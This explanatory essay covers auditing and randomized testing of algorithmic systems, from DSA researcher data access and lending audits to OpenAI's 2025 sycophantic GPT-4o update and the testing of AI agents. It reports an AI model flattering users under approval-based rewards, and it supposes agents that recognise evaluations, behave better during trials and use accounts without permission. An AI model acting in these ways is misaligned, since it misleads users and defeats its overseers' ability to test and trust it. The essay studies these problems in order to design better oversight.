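Researchers would have less need for browser extensions if they could see the platforms' own experiments, but they have lost access even to data they once had. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

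The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal way to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. A national regulator then decides whether to approve them as "vetted researchers".

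The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what vetted researchers may request:

- records of what individual users saw and how they responded
- data that the platform uses to personalize recommendations
- advertising prices
- logs of changes to content moderation systems
- results of A/B tests of new features

A platform's commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, though they can lead to stricter security conditions. The logs could help with a problem in the 2020 Facebook study, where outsiders did not know exactly when Meta had made its emergency changes.

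Researchers can request data under these rules, but the regulation's examples do not include ordering a new experiment. A platform can also object that the data do not exist, for instance because it has never run a year-long holdout. The Knight-Georgetown proposal would fill that gap by requiring platforms to generate the evidence.

Access also depends on enforcement. The Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that found the company had restricted researchers' access even to public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms can interpret "data" narrowly as aggregated, predefined datasets because the law never defines the term. A researcher studying an A/B test might then get the average effect without the details needed to find out who was harmed.

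### Loans, jobs and benefits

Serious consequences are normal in lending, hiring and public benefits, but some decisions about what to show in a feed may have them too. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" under privacy law.

A shop can withhold an ad from anyone for any reason, but a benefits office usually can't withhold a payment that way, because the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions to it. Refusing an eligible family at random would probably be unlawful and would certainly be unfair. Lenders and employers have more discretion, but a random refusal could still keep someone from getting a home or a job.

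An overseer can sometimes withhold the software instead of the benefit, by sending some cases to people. Suppose an office randomly assigns 5,000 applications to an automated system and 5,000 to human caseworkers. Senior staff then review every decision without knowing who or what made it. Suppose they find 200 wrongful refusals by the software and 100 by the caseworkers. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17, so a gap of 100 is far too large to be chance. Every applicant gets a decision, and the office can correct the mistakes. The test is fair to applicants only if the office has no good reason beforehand to think that one method is worse.

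Lenders have a different problem, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. A lender could approve 500 applicants chosen at random from those its software rejected. If 450 of them repaid, the repayment rate among all such applicants would probably be between 87% and 93%, and the lender could judge whether the software was too strict. The experiment would not deny anyone a loan, but the 50 people who did not repay might end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

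Hiring experiments also suffer from interference. If a company has ten vacancies, any change that helps one applicant get a job takes it away from another.

### Testing with made-up applicants

Auditors can avoid experimenting on real people by submitting invented cases. An auditor might send a lender's software 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender and compare the decisions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this black-box access, because the auditor sees the inputs and outputs but not how the system works. They argue that auditors should get at least this level of access. It doesn't expose a company's code, the same test works on different kinds of models, and an auditor can run the test before anyone relies on the system.

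New York City's Local Law 144 already requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year after that.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption, like a legal presumption, determines who has the burden of proof. For example, suppose the law allows a gap of up to five percentage points between approval rates for men and women. An auditor submits 1,000 male and 1,000 female profiles, all chosen at random, and the software approves 50% of the men and 47% of the women. The gap is three points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7.

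The auditor has not shown that the gap exceeds five points, but it could well do so. The lender therefore passes if the law presumes that it complies, and fails if it has to prove compliance. An auditor can't know how many queries are enough until lawmakers decide whether it is worse to pass a lender that exceeds the limit or to fail one that complies.

A query-based audit can reveal unequal treatment of two otherwise identical applicants, which a holdout's average would hide. But it cannot measure what happens to people afterward, such as whether a loan helped them or left them in debt. Cen and Alur also warn that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice.

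A company could also cheat by showing the auditor a fair model and then replacing it with a more accurate but possibly unfair one. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* In their setup, the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again.

For a simple model, a few well-chosen questions can prevent this. If a lender's only rule is a minimum income, and the software approves someone earning $40,000, it must also approve someone earning $50,000. A very flexible model has no such constraint, so if there are 100,000 possible applicants and the auditor asks about 1,000, the company can change its answers for the other 99,000. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better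 than picking them at random. In their experiments, more flexible models were also easier to manipulate.

This is a worst case, and a company that swapped models would risk being caught by a whistleblower or a later audit. The possibility still weakens Cen and Alur's argument that answers from black-box access are firm evidence about the system, because they are firm evidence only about the model the auditor queried, which may not be the one that decides real applications.

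An auditor can reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of real decisions made after the audit. To pass that check, the company would have to treat its real applicants fairly. Holdouts have the same advantage because they measure the system in normal use.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Companies that make AI assistants already run randomized tests on their users. One of these tests went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

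OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

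Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behavior, along with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

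The results were good, but the testers were uneasy. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

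The A/B test was probably accurate in showing that people liked the update, at least at first. But thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to score well even if its advice had become worse. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI could instead have measured sycophancy directly. For example, it could have had two simulated users describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and counted how often the model told both that they were right. This query-based audit would not depend on whether users enjoyed the answers. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

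The testers were right to be uneasy, but it is hard to know how much weight their opinion deserved at the time, because OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. It also gives no figures for the size, length or results of the A/B test. The account is still fairly credible, because OpenAI admits that it overruled a warning.

The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that the problem goes beyond one update. If a company repeatedly uses A/B tests to choose which version to release, it will gradually select for models that keep people coming back, even if nobody trains a model to do so. A holdout that kept some users on an older model for a year would have been far too slow to catch the April update, but it could show whether this selection was happening. It would need to measure something other than usage, such as whether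 people later regretted following the model's advice.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine some of these tests. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and ChatGPT must comply with the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vetted researchers could then ask for the results of A/B tests that bear on a systemic risk, such as harm to users' mental health. OpenAI might argue that it has to share results only for ChatGPT's search features.

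### When one failure outweighs everything else

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing software or managing accounts, are harder to judge by their average effect. Suppose an agent saves a company $20 on a typical task, but in one task out of a million it destroys records worth $50 million. The disasters cost an average of $50 a task, so the company loses $30 a task overall.

A test on 100,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of including no disaster, in which case it would show a gain of $20 a task. If one disaster occurred, the test would show a loss of $480 a task. Neither result is close to the truth. Even if the test included no disasters, an overseer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

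Auditors could still use a holdout to answer many questions about agents, such as whether they save time or create extra work for other people. They could also compare how often two versions of an agent make smaller mistakes that might lead to a disaster, such as using an account without permission. If one version did this 100 times in 100,000 tasks and the other did it 150 times in the same number of tasks, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. However, the version that made fewer small mistakes would not necessarily cause fewer disasters.

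Agents can also interfere with the control group. If an agent damages a database that the whole company uses, the teams without agents will suffer too, so the comparison could understate a serious failure. Testing agents in separate companies, or on separate copies of the company's systems, would reduce this problem.

In 2026, some developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, described signs that models can recognize when they are being evaluated. A model that recognizes a laboratory test might behave better than it would in actual use, much as the company in Godinot and colleagues' study shows the auditor a fairer model. This matters less in a live holdout, because the tasks are real and the agent has to do them well to get a good result.

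A trial's results may not hold if the trial differs from ordinary use. Suppose a developer gives a new agent to 1% of customers for a month before releasing it to everyone. If the agent could tell the trial from the full release, it might behave well only during the trial. Keeping a small holdout after the release would let the developer check whether the agent's effects had changed. The agent might also learn which of its actions the developer records, so the developer should measure at least some outcomes from records the agent cannot see or alter, such as customers' own accounts.

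A live test can detect a disaster only after it has happened. Developers therefore still need laboratory tests for failures that would be unacceptable even once, and a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most in those tests.
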